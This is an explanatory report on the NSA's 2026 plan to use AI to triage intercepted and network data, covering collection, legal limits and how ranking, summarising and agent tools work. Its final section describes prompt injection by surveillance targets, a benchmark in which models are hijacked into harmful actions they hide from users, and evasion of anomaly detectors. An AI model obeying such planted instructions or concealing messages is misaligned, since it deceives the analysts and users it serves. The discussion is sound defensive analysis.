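# The NSA's plan to use AI to help analysts sift vast data

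## What the NSA said in September 2026

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency in charge of signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and from electronic signals such as radar. It also helps protect the government's most sensitive computer networks. On 8 September 2026, David Imbordino, who heads the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, said the NSA is looking at using artificial intelligence (AI) to sort far more of the data it collects. He was speaking at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, on a panel of officials from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

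Imbordino called this sorting "triage", which in intelligence work means ranking a large body of material by likely importance so that people read the most important items first. Suppose 10,000 intercepted messages arrive overnight and an analyst has time to read 200. Good triage puts the messages that matter among those 200, because nobody will read the other 9,800.

### The remarks in two press accounts

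Two news outlets quote different sentences from Imbordino. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, he says the agency is "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". He adds that volume "has always been a problem" and that AI might help the agency get "to the nuggets" faster.

The reporter paraphrased the comparison with work that now takes days or weeks, and quoted only the words "much more quickly" in that passage. The forecast that analysts will probably use such tools in the near future and the mention of finding anomalies are also paraphrases. The subheading puts "much faster" in quotation marks, but the body of the article never quotes that phrase.

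CIO Dive seems to quote the sentence that was paraphrased. In it, Imbordino describes a future in which AI examines "disparate pieces of information" and gives people results they can use "much more quickly". He doesn't mention days or weeks there, though he may well have done so in a sentence that CIO Dive left out. Even then, they would only roughly describe how long some tasks take today. Neither article reports him saying how long the same tasks take with AI.

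The outlets also differ on what the remarks were about. Defense One relates them to the data the NSA takes in each day, which includes intercepted foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. CIO Dive presents them as an example of how AI is changing cyber defence, and quotes Imbordino on going through "volume and noise to get to the signal a lot quicker". The difference matters because network defenders work largely with logs and alerts, while intelligence analysts may read other people's private email. The quoted words fit both kinds of work, and Imbordino's directorate does both, so he may have meant both, but neither outlet quotes him naming a source of data.

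At another session of the summit, he predicted that AI would become "a game changer for defense" but warned that it "can't outrun the basics", meaning ordinary security measures. Among his Five Eyes colleagues, Rajiv Gupta, Canada's cyber security chief, spoke of improvements of 10 to 100 times, while Catriona Robinson, the head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, told the audience to resist a "breathless rush" towards new tools.

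In these accounts, Imbordino gives no programme name or budget. He does not say which AI model the NSA would use, on which data, or from what date, and he reports no test. The phrase "looking at how to use" describes an intention rather than announcing a finished system.

Earlier reporting is consistent with this. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*, published some months before the summit, described the agency as still grappling with how best to bring AI into its own operations. It also reported that Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, had said the agency was actively trying to understand how the various models could be used. Some part of the agency may already use classified tools, but Imbordino did not describe any.

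US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in computer networks and shares a director and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, with the NSA, has been more open. According to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), the command requested $5 million for an effort named "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027. The stated purpose in its budget documents is to let operators process large volumes of data, identify malicious activity and respond faster than people could alone, which is close to what Imbordino described. But the money is for Cyber Command's operators and does not measure what the NSA spends on its analysts.

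### An agency with two missions

The NSA (2026) describes itself as the US government's leader in cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. It says this includes both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity products and services. The agency is part of the Defense Department and supplies intelligence to military commanders and civilian policymakers. Army General Joshua Rudd has led it since March 2026.

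For much of its history the agency kept the two missions in separate divisions, one that listened to foreign communications and one that protected American ones. A reorganisation that began in 2016 merged much of their operational work. In 2019 the agency announced the Cybersecurity Directorate, which started work on 1 October that year. The NSA (2019) said the directorate "unifies" the foreign intelligence and cyber defence missions. Its task is to prevent and eradicate threats to National Security Systems, which carry the government's classified and military information, and to the networks of the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the armed forces.

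Joining the missions lets each use what the other learns. Intercepted communications can reveal which computers a foreign hacking group uses, and defenders who know this can block those computers before an attack. Intelligence staff can also use traces that hackers leave in an American network to work out whom to watch abroad. A cybersecurity chief therefore has good reason to care about sorting intercepts. But a different part of the agency, the Operations Directorate, has done much of the NSA's analysis of foreign communications. When Imbordino says "we", he could mean his own staff or the whole NSA, and the plan would be much larger if he means the whole NSA.

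Imbordino is a career insider. The Record, citing unnamed sources, reported that he had been the directorate's acting head before becoming its first permanent head in about a year. The NSA declined to comment on the appointment at the time.

### What an AI tool would be sorting

Three terms help explain what triage could involve. Raw data is collected material that nobody has yet evaluated or cleared of information about Americans. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or an email address, the agency uses to pick out communications. A query is a search of data the agency has already collected.

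The law attaches duties to some queries, and many of those duties protect US persons, who include US citizens, permanent residents and certain US organisations. The NSA's data can include their messages even when the agency is targeting someone else. For instance, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows warrantless collection of the communications of foreigners abroad, some of whom write to Americans.

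"An AI" is as broad a description as "data". It could mean fairly simple software that sorts messages. Most of the current interest, though, is in large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, translate, summarise and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out several steps on its own, such as running searches and reading the results.

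Imbordino did not say which of these he had in mind. He referred to disparate pieces of information, so he may have meant something more ambitious than ranking messages one at a time. In another invented example, a tool could give an email a high score because it mentions a missile part. Connecting that email to a shipping record and a phone call made two weeks earlier would be closer to what an agent does. But he called the plan itself "triage", which fits the simpler tool equally well.

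The NSA may have a wide choice of models. In August, Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### Faster attacks and fewer staff

By the time the panel met, Western cyber agencies had become much more worried about attackers using AI. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to transform both attack and defence, and described the timescale as "not years, it is months". They wrote that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack, and urged organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can reach critical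 ones.

Imbordino signed for the NSA. His double role is common among the allies. The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber centres, which also signed, are all part of their countries' signals intelligence agencies (GCHQ in Britain's case). The sixth signatory was the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body.

The alliance's members routinely exchange electronic intelligence, and the NSA's new director wants them to exchange more. People who heard his first address to the workforce described that push to reporters on condition of anonymity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *New NSA director pushes for more intel-sharing with allies in internal meeting* (2026). More sharing would presumably mean more material to sort.

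The June statement also recommends using AI for defence, to find flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster to incidents. Defense One understood Imbordino's September remarks to cover sorting intercepted communications as well, which the June statement does not mention.

In October, Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director from 2018 to 2024, cited data from the security company CrowdStrike that shows how much faster attacks have become. In 2018, intruders took hours to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. As of 2025, they took an average of 29 minutes (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Defenders used to aim to notice an intrusion within one minute, decide what to do within ten and act within sixty, but an hour is now too long.

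Nakasone blames AI for the change, but the figure shows only that intruders got faster, and other improvements in their methods may have contributed. He also sits on the board of OpenAI, which sells AI models. Whatever made intruders faster, analysis that takes days will arrive too late to stop an attack that can spread in half an hour.

Also at the Billington summit, US national cyber director Sean Cairncross put less weight on new dangers, arguing that AI has exposed long-standing weaknesses rather than created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

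The NSA also shed around 2,000 employees in 2025, according to three unnamed people cited in Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). The total includes both dismissals and voluntary departures, and how many were analysts is not public. Imbordino does not cite the cuts as a reason for machine sorting in either account of his remarks, though having fewer people to handle the same amount of data is an obvious one.

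### The reorganisation

Five days after the panel, The Washington Post broke the news that the NSA was reorganizing. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) added details from several unnamed sources the same day. Five mission centres, devoted to China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, would replace the existing directorates. The sources said the aim was to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. Rudd had told the workforce about the changes earlier in September and set a 30-day timeline for them. A former official expected the centres to be fully operational by January 2027.

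The reorganisation could change who runs the triage plan. Imbordino spoke as head of a directorate that may soon become a mission centre, and the AI centre is to have its own chief. The tools he described might belong to either centre, or to global intelligence. Matishak's sources left many such questions open. A current and a former official said the agency's leaders knew the speed of the change would "break things".

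Current and former officials regard the agency's 2016 reorganisation as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion. The agency abandoned a later plan, EVO25, which dated from around the start of the second Trump administration. Nakasone thought the new overhaul was probably necessary, and said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

The reorganization has probably begun, but there is no official start date to check against the plan. In mid-September, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that implementation should begin in October. On 6 October, about when Rudd's 30 days would have run out, Otto still called the overhaul "reported". By 2 November, Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) treated it as under way. The article links the five new centres to a recruitment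 drive, with both meant to make the agency more agile after the upheaval of 2025.

The NSA did not answer Matishak's request for comment. The news list on its website (NSA, 2026) has no items between 10 September and 17 November about the reorganisation or AI tools for analysts. The most closely related item, dated 20 October, is guidance for organisations that test advanced AI. It covers AI agents that take significant actions their users did not intend, such as entering systems without permission or moving sensitive data out of them.

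## How intercepted data are collected, filtered and searched

The NSA calls the path from an intercepted signal to a finished report its production cycle. In *How We Found Bin Laden*, a September 2024 episode of the NSA's podcast, Natalie Laing, then the agency's director of operations, described five phases: targeting, collection, processing, analysis and reporting. Machines and people drop material along the way, so far less is reported than collected. The triage Imbordino described would probably fit between processing and analysis, where analysts have more readable messages than they can read.

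### Choosing a target

The cycle starts with a question from the government, such as whether a country is about to test a missile. The agency decides where to look by consulting the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a list of the government's intelligence needs. According to Laing, the agency can pursue a signal only if it is foreign and someone such as the President or the Director of National Intelligence has set a requirement for it. Analysts turn the requirement into targets, and each target into selectors.

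Targeting is easiest to follow under Section 702, because the intelligence agencies have published a guide to the law, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. An analyst first researches whether the proposed target is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to communicate foreign intelligence. Three specially trained analysts then review the proposal, and the Justice Department later reviews a record of every decision. People do most of this work, so a queue can form before the agency has intercepted anything, and a tool that sorts intercepts would not shorten it.

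### Interception and the first discard

Once the NSA has approved a target under Section 702, the government orders American companies, such as email providers, to hand over the target's communications. It gives them a selector, such as an email address, and they supply the messages linked to it. Most of the agency's collection abroad is done under Executive Order 12333, without court supervision. Laing says only that the NSA has "places around the world" where it gathers signals.

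An antenna picks up every signal within range, including unwanted ones. Laing gives the example of the search for Osama bin Laden, in which a signal from his courier was worth following but one right next to it from a local taxi driver would not have been. She says the NSA builds "thresholds" into the whole process to test whether a signal is still foreign and still meets a requirement.

She doesn't say how much this software decides on its own, but it must decide a good deal because large numbers of signals arrive at once. The main danger is losing signals rather than delaying them. If a threshold discards the courier's call, no later tool can rank it.

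### Making the data readable

The data left after filtering are often useless to an analyst until software has processed them. A recording may contain hundreds of phone calls that software has to separate. An email may include a scanned letter, which can't be searched until a program identifies the file type, turns the image into text and recognises the language. Laing calls processing perhaps one of the biggest and most complicated tasks in the cycle.

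Breaking encryption is the hardest part of the process. Computers do some of the codebreaking and occasionally all of it, Laing says, but the agency still cannot break some codes. Messages in those codes may remain unread for years, and faster reading would not help decipher them.

At Stanford in 2017, Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's head of research, described the difficulty with intercepted speech: "The adversary does not speak clearly in English with nice statements into a mic." The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2022) reproduces the remark in *Interview with the Head of the NSA's Research Directorate*, along with a description of the agency's material as unclear, often stolen data in hundreds of languages and even more technical formats. A backlog can therefore form in one language or format but not in others, for example when the agency has few speakers of a dialect.

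### Storage, queries and reading

Processed material goes into databases, where analysts search it with queries. The Section 702 guide compares this to looking for an email in an inbox by typing a word or phrase. Under Section 702, analysts may run a query only if they have a specific factual basis for expecting it to find foreign intelligence, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog.

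A query returns a list of messages, and the most obvious backlog forms as analysts read through it. If a query returns 3,000 messages and an analyst can read 200 a day, reading them all takes 15 working days. A narrower query would return fewer messages but might miss an important one. Messages that no query retrieves form a second, less visible backlog. Under Section 702, the agencies must delete unevaluated material after a set period, so some of these messages may be deleted before anyone looks at them.

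Language analysts do more than translate literally. Laing points out that they can't ask the speaker what a remark meant, so they draw on what they know about the target. They may recognise a voice, or notice that two people who have never spoken before are on the phone and wonder why.

Volume is not always the problem. Jon Darby, a former NSA director of operations who led counterterrorism analysts during the bin Laden search, said of the intelligence that finally located him that "it wasn't a huge amount of data". Analysts had suspected since the autumn of 2001 that a courier might lead to bin Laden, but finding him still took about nine and a half years, with dozens of leads and long periods when there were none. Darby compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle with pieces scattered across town and some that don't exist. Better triage helps analysts find information already in the collected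 data, and for much of that search the information they needed was probably not there.

### The written report

An analyst who finds something writes a report for people who can act on it, such as White House staff, military commanders or allied agencies. Laing says reports go out every hour and "probably every minute". They must not contain opinion or embellishment, or reveal how the NSA obtained the information. Analysts usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1", unless the reader needs the name to understand the intelligence.

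Several people check each report before the agency releases it. The checks protect sources and catch mistakes, but they also add another delay. If analysts write drafts twice as fast and the number of reviewers stays the same, the backlog moves from the analysts to the reviewers.

### How much material there is

The most useful public measure of scale is the number of Section 702 targets. HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives an official estimate of 129,080 for 2017. Del Valle (2024) reported in The Verge that there were about 268,600 in 2023, and the number had thus doubled in six years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which publishes these counts every year, announced in April 2026 that the number had risen in 2025 as well.

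The NSA can collect far more messages than it has targets. If each target in 2023 sent or received 50 messages a day, an average invented for illustration, the NSA would collect more than 13 million a day from this programme alone. Laing calls the agency's volume "pretty significant" but gives no number, and Defense One's report on Imbordino's remarks has no daily figure. The intelligence agencies also say they have been unable to reliably estimate how often they collect Americans' communications under Section 702.

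Section 702's contribution to finished intelligence is better documented. In 2025, 24% of the NSA's reports contained Section 702 information, according to the guide. The other 76% relied entirely on other collection, which the target counts exclude. The share is much higher in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president. PCLOB found that Section 702 information reported by the NSA appeared in 59% of the brief's articles in 2024 and 63% in 2025.

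These percentages include every article that used the information, whether as its main point or as a single supporting detail. The agencies also published the guide while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law, so they had a strong incentive to choose figures that made the programme look valuable.

### Automation before language models

The NSA was using machines to process intercepts long before chatbots existed. The best public evidence concerns speech. An analyst can skim a page in seconds but has to listen to a phone call in close to real time, and nobody can search a recording for a word until a person or machine has transcribed it.

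The Intercept (2015) reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the agency widely used automatic speech recognition. The transcripts were imperfect but good enough to let analysts scan and search far more conversations than they could listen to. There had been earlier hints. In 1999 Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, noticed an NSA patent that mentioned "machine transcribed speech". A 2009 British intelligence assessment credited most of the progress in the field to a US military research programme that the NSA had helped to steer. In 2011 the US intelligence agencies' research arm announced Babel, a project to make recorded speech searchable in any human language.

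Leaked documents show that the NSA used transcription widely, but The Intercept could not establish which calls the agency transcribed or how often. When asked about the technology in 2015, Robert Litt, the intelligence community's chief lawyer, would not acknowledge that it existed.

The NSA also used to collect some communications that mentioned a target's selector, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. To find them, software had to search the contents of messages between other people. The agency stopped the practice in 2017, PCLOB notes, and Congress permanently banned it in 2024.

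Contact analysis requires only call records, which show which numbers were in touch, when and for how long, and not the content of the calls. An analyst starts with a suspect's number, lists everyone it called, and then lists everyone those people called. If each number has 40 contacts and none overlap, the first step yields 40 numbers, the second 1,600 and the third 64,000. A computer can easily produce this list, but people then have to work out which numbers matter. The NSA's bulk collection of American phone records, which Snowden exposed in 2013 and Congress ended in 2015, existed largely for this kind of search.

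In each of these cases, automation made more material searchable without adding people to read it. Transcription, for example, turned recordings into large amounts of text. This is partly why language models interested the agency's researchers.

Gilbert Herrera, who became head of NSA research in 2021, said in The Record's *The NSA's research chief on emerging tech* (2023) that he had never thought AI could help with research itself but was beginning to change his mind. He called what it had done with writing "beyond belief" and saw much more opportunity in the near term. He later named three uses that suited the NSA, MeriTalk reported: supporting human analysis, finding new insights in old data and speeding up decisions. The second would apply to material that analysts have already searched or have never opened.

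Herrera also had doubts. He compared AI to the early internet, whose designers left security until later, and said in 2023 that he had no opinion yet on whether AI developers had done better. He also worried about the models' energy use. None of his published remarks describes a test of a language model on intercepts.

Rudd (2026), the agency's current director, told a House subcommittee in April that the NSA was investing in AI and automation to deliver insights faster, but his *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* named no tool or result. The Section 702 guide confirms that the NSA uses machine learning, the broader technique behind language models, alongside human review to audit queries its analysts have already run.

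### One intrusion, three clues

Cyber defence is the clearest example of why people want machines to connect information as well as rank it. Skilled intruders now use little malicious software, according to Daniel McCormack, chief information officer of Imbordino's directorate, in SIGNAL Media's *Stealth in the Face of Adversaries*. They steal administrators' passwords, use their tools and spend time learning how the network works, so in the victim's records they look like employees doing their jobs.

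Intelligence from outside the network can reveal intruders. McCormack says that a finding from one victim might lead the NSA to three more, and that applying the same method across everyone the agency deals with can quickly turn three into 300. He doesn't say how long this takes or how much of the work people do.

In an invented example, a company in Ohio that makes valves for submarines shares its network records with the NSA. The records list the time of every outside connection, the addresses at both ends, the account in use and the amount of data, but not the contents. One line shows an administrator's account sending three gigabytes to an unfamiliar server abroad at 10:10 on a Thursday night, which could be a theft or a backup.

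An analyst queries the NSA's stored data for a server's address and gets 60 results. The server belongs to a hosting company with many customers, and 59 of the results concern other people. The remaining result is a rental receipt sent to an email account that the NSA already targets.

The analyst then searches for everything that account sent during the same week and gets 35 short messages in a foreign language. In one, the user tells a friend that he got the drawings on Friday morning "with the caretaker's key". He mentions neither the company nor the server, so a search for either would have missed the message. To understand it, a language analyst has to know from earlier conversations that this group calls network administrators "caretakers". The days also seem not to match until someone notices that the user lives nine hours ahead of Ohio, so 10:10 on Thursday night there is 7:10 on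 Friday morning for him.

None of these three clues is enough by itself. The network record shows a transfer that might be legitimate, the receipt shows only who rented the server, and the message describes a theft without naming the victim. Before warning the company, the analyst also has to find out whether its administrator was working that night.

The report must then be useful to people who may not know where the information came from. Dave Luber, who led the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2024, said in the NSA's *Cybersecurity is National Security* that the agency had learned to separate "what we know from how we know it". Here, the company needs the server's address and the name of the stolen account, but it must not learn that the NSA is reading the thief's email.

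The times below are as invented as the case, but they show how a small amount of reading can take a week.

| Task | Work | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the company's records and find the transfer | 3 hours | None |
| Query the server address and read 60 results, at 5 minutes each | 5 hours | None |
| Read 35 messages in a foreign language | 2 hours | 1 day for a language analyst |
| Ask the company about its administrator | 1 hour | 1 day for an answer |
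| Write and check the report | 5 hours | 1 day for reviewers |

The work adds up to 16 hours, or two working days, and the waiting adds three more. The analyst can't save much time by starting everything at once, because they need the server address to find the receipt, the receipt to find the email account, and the account to find the message. The times in the table are also for an analyst who follows the right lead from the start. If three other odd transfers had appeared in the records that week, the analyst would have had to run separate queries to rule out each one.

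## How AI tools would sort the data

The NSA has not published a design for the tools Imbordino described, but several known methods fit his remarks, and NSA researchers have tried some of them on unclassified data. The fullest public account is *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's technical journal, The Next Wave. Its articles give their authors' views rather than the agency's, and the language models tested are from 2024 or earlier.

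One article covers a summer workshop where 43 researchers worked on a daily report tailored to each analyst. The organisers first imagined "the President's Daily Brief (PDB), but for everybody". By the third summer the idea also included a search engine, a summariser, a recommender and a chatbot, and the author admitted that a cynic might say a defined tool had become a "disparate collection of possibilities". Imbordino's plan may also become several tools. In the invented case of the Ohio valve maker, the analyst needed a network record, a rental receipt and a message in a foreign language, and no single method handles all three well.

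### Speech to text and translation

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into short slices and works out the most probable sequence of words. It produces a transcript, usually with the time of each phrase. A translation model then writes an English version of that text piece by piece. Both steps take little computing power, and a modern AI chip can transcribe speech many times faster than people talk.

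Engineers usually measure a transcript's accuracy by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number the speaker said. If the software transcribes "he did not send the drawings" as "he did send the drawings", it has dropped one word in six, so the error rate is 17%, but the meaning is reversed. Dropping an "um" from another six-word sentence gives the same error rate, so an analyst can't tell from a low average whether a particular sentence is right.

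Errors are more common on noisy lines, in slang and in languages with little training material. Code words cause trouble even without such errors. A perfect translation of the Ohio message still reads "with the caretaker's key", which would mislead a model without access to the group's earlier messages.

The NSA does not publish error rates for its own recordings, and in some languages it may struggle to measure them. At the 2024 workshop, researchers produced English summaries of foreign documents and relied on native speakers among the participants to check them. Testing the software on a rare dialect would take the agency's few speakers away from intercepts.

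### Ranking by meaning

Once everything is text, software can rank it. A keyword search finds only the words the analyst thought of, so many systems also compare meanings. An embedding model turns each message into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the model until texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The analyst's question becomes a vector too, and the software ranks the messages by their cosine similarity to it:

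cosine similarity = (q · m) ÷ (length of q × length of m)

Here q is the question's vector and m is the message's. To get q · m, the software multiplies each number in q by the matching number in m and adds the results. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Each vector below has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns shipping, weapons and leisure. The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear labels. The question "Is anyone shipping missile parts?" has the vector (3, 4, 0). Every vector here has a length of 5, so the software divides each dot product q · m by 5 × 5 = 25.

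| Message | Vector | q · m | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guidance units leave port on Friday" | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| "The missile film opens on Friday" | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 0.48 |
| "Bring a cake to the party" | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

A keyword search for "missile" would have returned only the film.

As a rule of thumb, a model does roughly two calculations per parameter (a number it learned in training) for each token (a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). A small embedding model with 300 million parameters therefore needs about 180 billion calculations for a 300-token message. At the hypothetical volume of 13 million such messages a day, one chip that does 100 trillion useful calculations a second could convert a day's messages in about six and a half hours. Comparing them all with a new question would then take seconds.

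NSA researchers and outside partners used 120 questions to test methods of ranking 113.5 million short passages from popular web pages. For each question, a language model wrote one summary from the top 20 passages in a keyword ranking and another from the top 20 in a vector ranking. GPT-4o judged the vector-based summary better for 56 questions and the keyword-based one better for 22, with the rest tied. When a second model, Mixtral 8x7B, judged the summaries, the result was 56 to 25 in favour of the vector-based ones.

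Of the team's five systems, the one that combined the two approaches was best at finding the top 100 passages. It added related words to the search, then re-ranked the results with vectors. It had the highest precision (the share of returned items that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant items it found).

Vector ranking has an advantage, at least on tidy English web pages and questions such as "dog age by teeth", but intercepts are messier. In the Ohio case, it would probably rank the caretaker message near the top for a question about stolen drawings, but might leave it near the bottom for one about administrators' accounts.

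### Anomalies in network records

Network records contain little language, so software looks for unusual behaviour instead. It learns what is normal for each account from the list of connections, then scores how far each new event departs from that. The simplest score subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread.

If the Ohio administrator's account normally sends 0.4 gigabytes a night, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the three-gigabyte transfer scores (3 − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 13. This arithmetic is simple enough for software to run on every connection as it happens. More elaborate detectors combine the hour, the destination and the order of events. The output is a ranked list of odd events, often with no explanation.

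Much unusual behaviour is innocent. An administrator who moves a backup to a new provider would also score 13. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and its partners, gives the example of a company merger, after which staff open files they never used before and a detector may mistake them for intruders. A detector can also miss a real theft. A thief who takes an extra 0.1 gigabytes a night for 30 nights gets the same three gigabytes without ever standing out.

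Many detectors retrain on recent data to keep up with such changes, which gives a patient attacker another way to exploit them. The Next Wave describes a fictional 2027 scenario in which foreign hackers obtain a copy of a military base's detector and craft slightly unusual traffic to slip past it. The NSA advises that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from natural drift in the data, and abrupt ones from an attack. This is a sensible first guess, but the attack in the scenario would look like drift.

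### Judging relevance against a written question

A language model can apply a more exact test than similarity. The software gives it one message and a written question, such as whether the message suggests that someone obtained a company's drawings without permission. The model answers yes, no or unclear, and quotes the words that support its answer. Messages about stealing drawings and messages about buying them may have similar vectors, but a language model can usually tell them apart. It can also apply an analyst's background notes to every message, such as a note that this group calls administrators "caretakers".

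By the same rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 60 trillion calculations to read a 300-token message, over 300 times as many as the embedding model. Reading all 13 million messages would take 90 of the same chips a full day, and the model would have to read them again for each new question. The NSA could presumably do that for a few questions, but probably not for every question from every analyst.

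The usual compromise is to rank every message with a method that takes little computing power, then run the more accurate language model on only the top of the list. One chip could process the top 5,000 messages in about 50 minutes. The language model would never process the message ranked 5,001st, however relevant it was.

Irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, can also sway models. When the NSA team asked GPT-4o and Mixtral which of two summaries was better, both tended to pick whichever came first. The team therefore ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and counted a win only if the same summary won both times. Between a third and a half of the comparisons then had no winner. Newer models may be less biased, but an agency could run the same check on any of them using twice as much computing.

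Another of the team's prototypes assigned secrecy levels to government documents. It split each document into small pieces of information, looked up the rules for each piece, and told the model to cite the rule it had used. Errors often came from the lookup, because a model that received the wrong rules could not classify the text correctly. The model also sometimes produced badly formatted answers that other software could not use.

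### Summaries that link to their sources

After ranking, an analyst may still have 50 relevant messages. A language model can summarize them in a few paragraphs and link each sentence to the messages behind it. Reading 50 messages once takes little computing compared with judging thousands. The summary may include something that isn't in the messages or leave out something important.

Linking a summary's claims to their sources helps analysts spot invented statements. The NSA team built a prototype that extracts the claims from both the sources and the summary, turns them into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. It marks direct matches in green, similar meanings in purple and claims it can't trace in yellow. The comparison can't settle every case, since "he paid for the drawings" and "he never paid for the drawings" may have very similar vectors. The team was also trying a second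 check, in which software writes a question from one text and tests whether the other text gives the same answer.

A link can also lead to a message that contradicts the sentence citing it. In a workshop project, this was rare but could happen more often when the researchers required more citations, although the extra citations reduced the number of invented statements.

Links from a summary to its source do not show an analyst what the summary omits. For example, a summary of the 35 Ohio messages might correctly state, with a good link, that the user told a friend he had received the drawings, but omit "on Friday morning", the detail that matched the message to the transfer. The NSA prototype highlights only the source text that the summary used so that people can find such gaps, but they would have to read the text that the summary was meant to let them skip.

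### An agent that connects the pieces

An AI agent with a lead and access to search tools could look for connections between scattered records. It writes a search, reads the results, notes what it found and chooses the next search, until it has an answer or reaches a limit. In the Ohio case, it would follow the same trail as the analyst, from the server's address to the thief's message. It would then propose a chain of events, with a link to each record.

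An NSA prototype from 2024 shows why a single search is often not enough. It could answer "What time is the flight to Denver departing from BWI?" but had trouble listing every product mentioned in a large collection. The researchers also warned that if one batch of documents linked person A to person B and another linked B to C, the model might never connect A with C. This weakness has probably shrunk, because current models can take in much more text at once and an agent that finds B's name in one search can look it up in the next.

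Mistakes can build up from one step to the next. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only about 81% of the time. An agent that picks the wrong customer out of the hosting company's 60 results may still find someone who mentions drawings, and its report will look as tidy as a correct one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NSA co-wrote, also warns that one agent can invent something and others can accept it as true. It adds that a model with search tools may still rely on what it learned in training without making this clear.

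Computing time depends on how many leads the agent follows. If it starts with five leads and follows five more from each one for two further stages, it runs 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 searches. If each search returns 20 messages, the large model reads 3,100 messages, which takes the chip about half an hour, or longer if the agent rereads its notes at every step. Limiting the number of searches saves computing time but may stop the agent one step before it finds the answer.

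### When targets write what the machine reads

The NSA's tools would process text written by foreign targets, some of whom suspect they are being monitored. The agency therefore can't assume that most of the writers were honest, as a company can when it searches its own files.

A surveillance target could try prompt injection by adding a line to a message that tells any AI system to rate it as unimportant. Unlike a keyword search, a language model might obey that line, because it receives the analyst's question and the intercepted message as one stream of text. Developers train models to put the user's instructions first, but the training doesn't always work.

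*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, including leading models of 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

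In one scenario similar to an analyst's triage, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the summary looks normal, so the user has no reason to look for the missing message.

The rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation, knew which action they had to trigger, watched the model's response and could try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use. A surveillance target would get no response from the NSA's tool but could practise on a commercial model that the target thought the agency might use. The researchers found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios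 and on several families of models.

The protection a low attack success rate gives the agency depends on the attacker's goal. A group trying to hide its messages at a success rate of 0.5% would still leave 199 out of 200 visible. An attacker trying to hijack an AI agent that can delete files may need only one success, and 200 independent attempts at 0.5% give a 63% chance of at least one.

Filters can look for hidden instructions, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call these input controls only a partial remedy. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten some defences with no previously reported successful attacks. A stronger protection is to limit the damage by having the model judge each message separately and giving it no power to delete or send anything, so that an instruction in one message can't cause another message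 to be hidden. An agent that connects messages can't have quite the same protection, because it needs to read them together.

Injection also risks drawing attention to the target. Few people write instructions to an AI system in an email to a friend, so a filter that finds them should pass the message to an analyst instead of discarding it.

People can plant false information without tricking the software. If they think their phones are tapped, they can discuss a shipment that doesn't exist. Spies did this long before AI, but a language model can now write weeks of consistent messages for 12 accounts, and an AI agent looking for confirmation would find 12 sources that agree.

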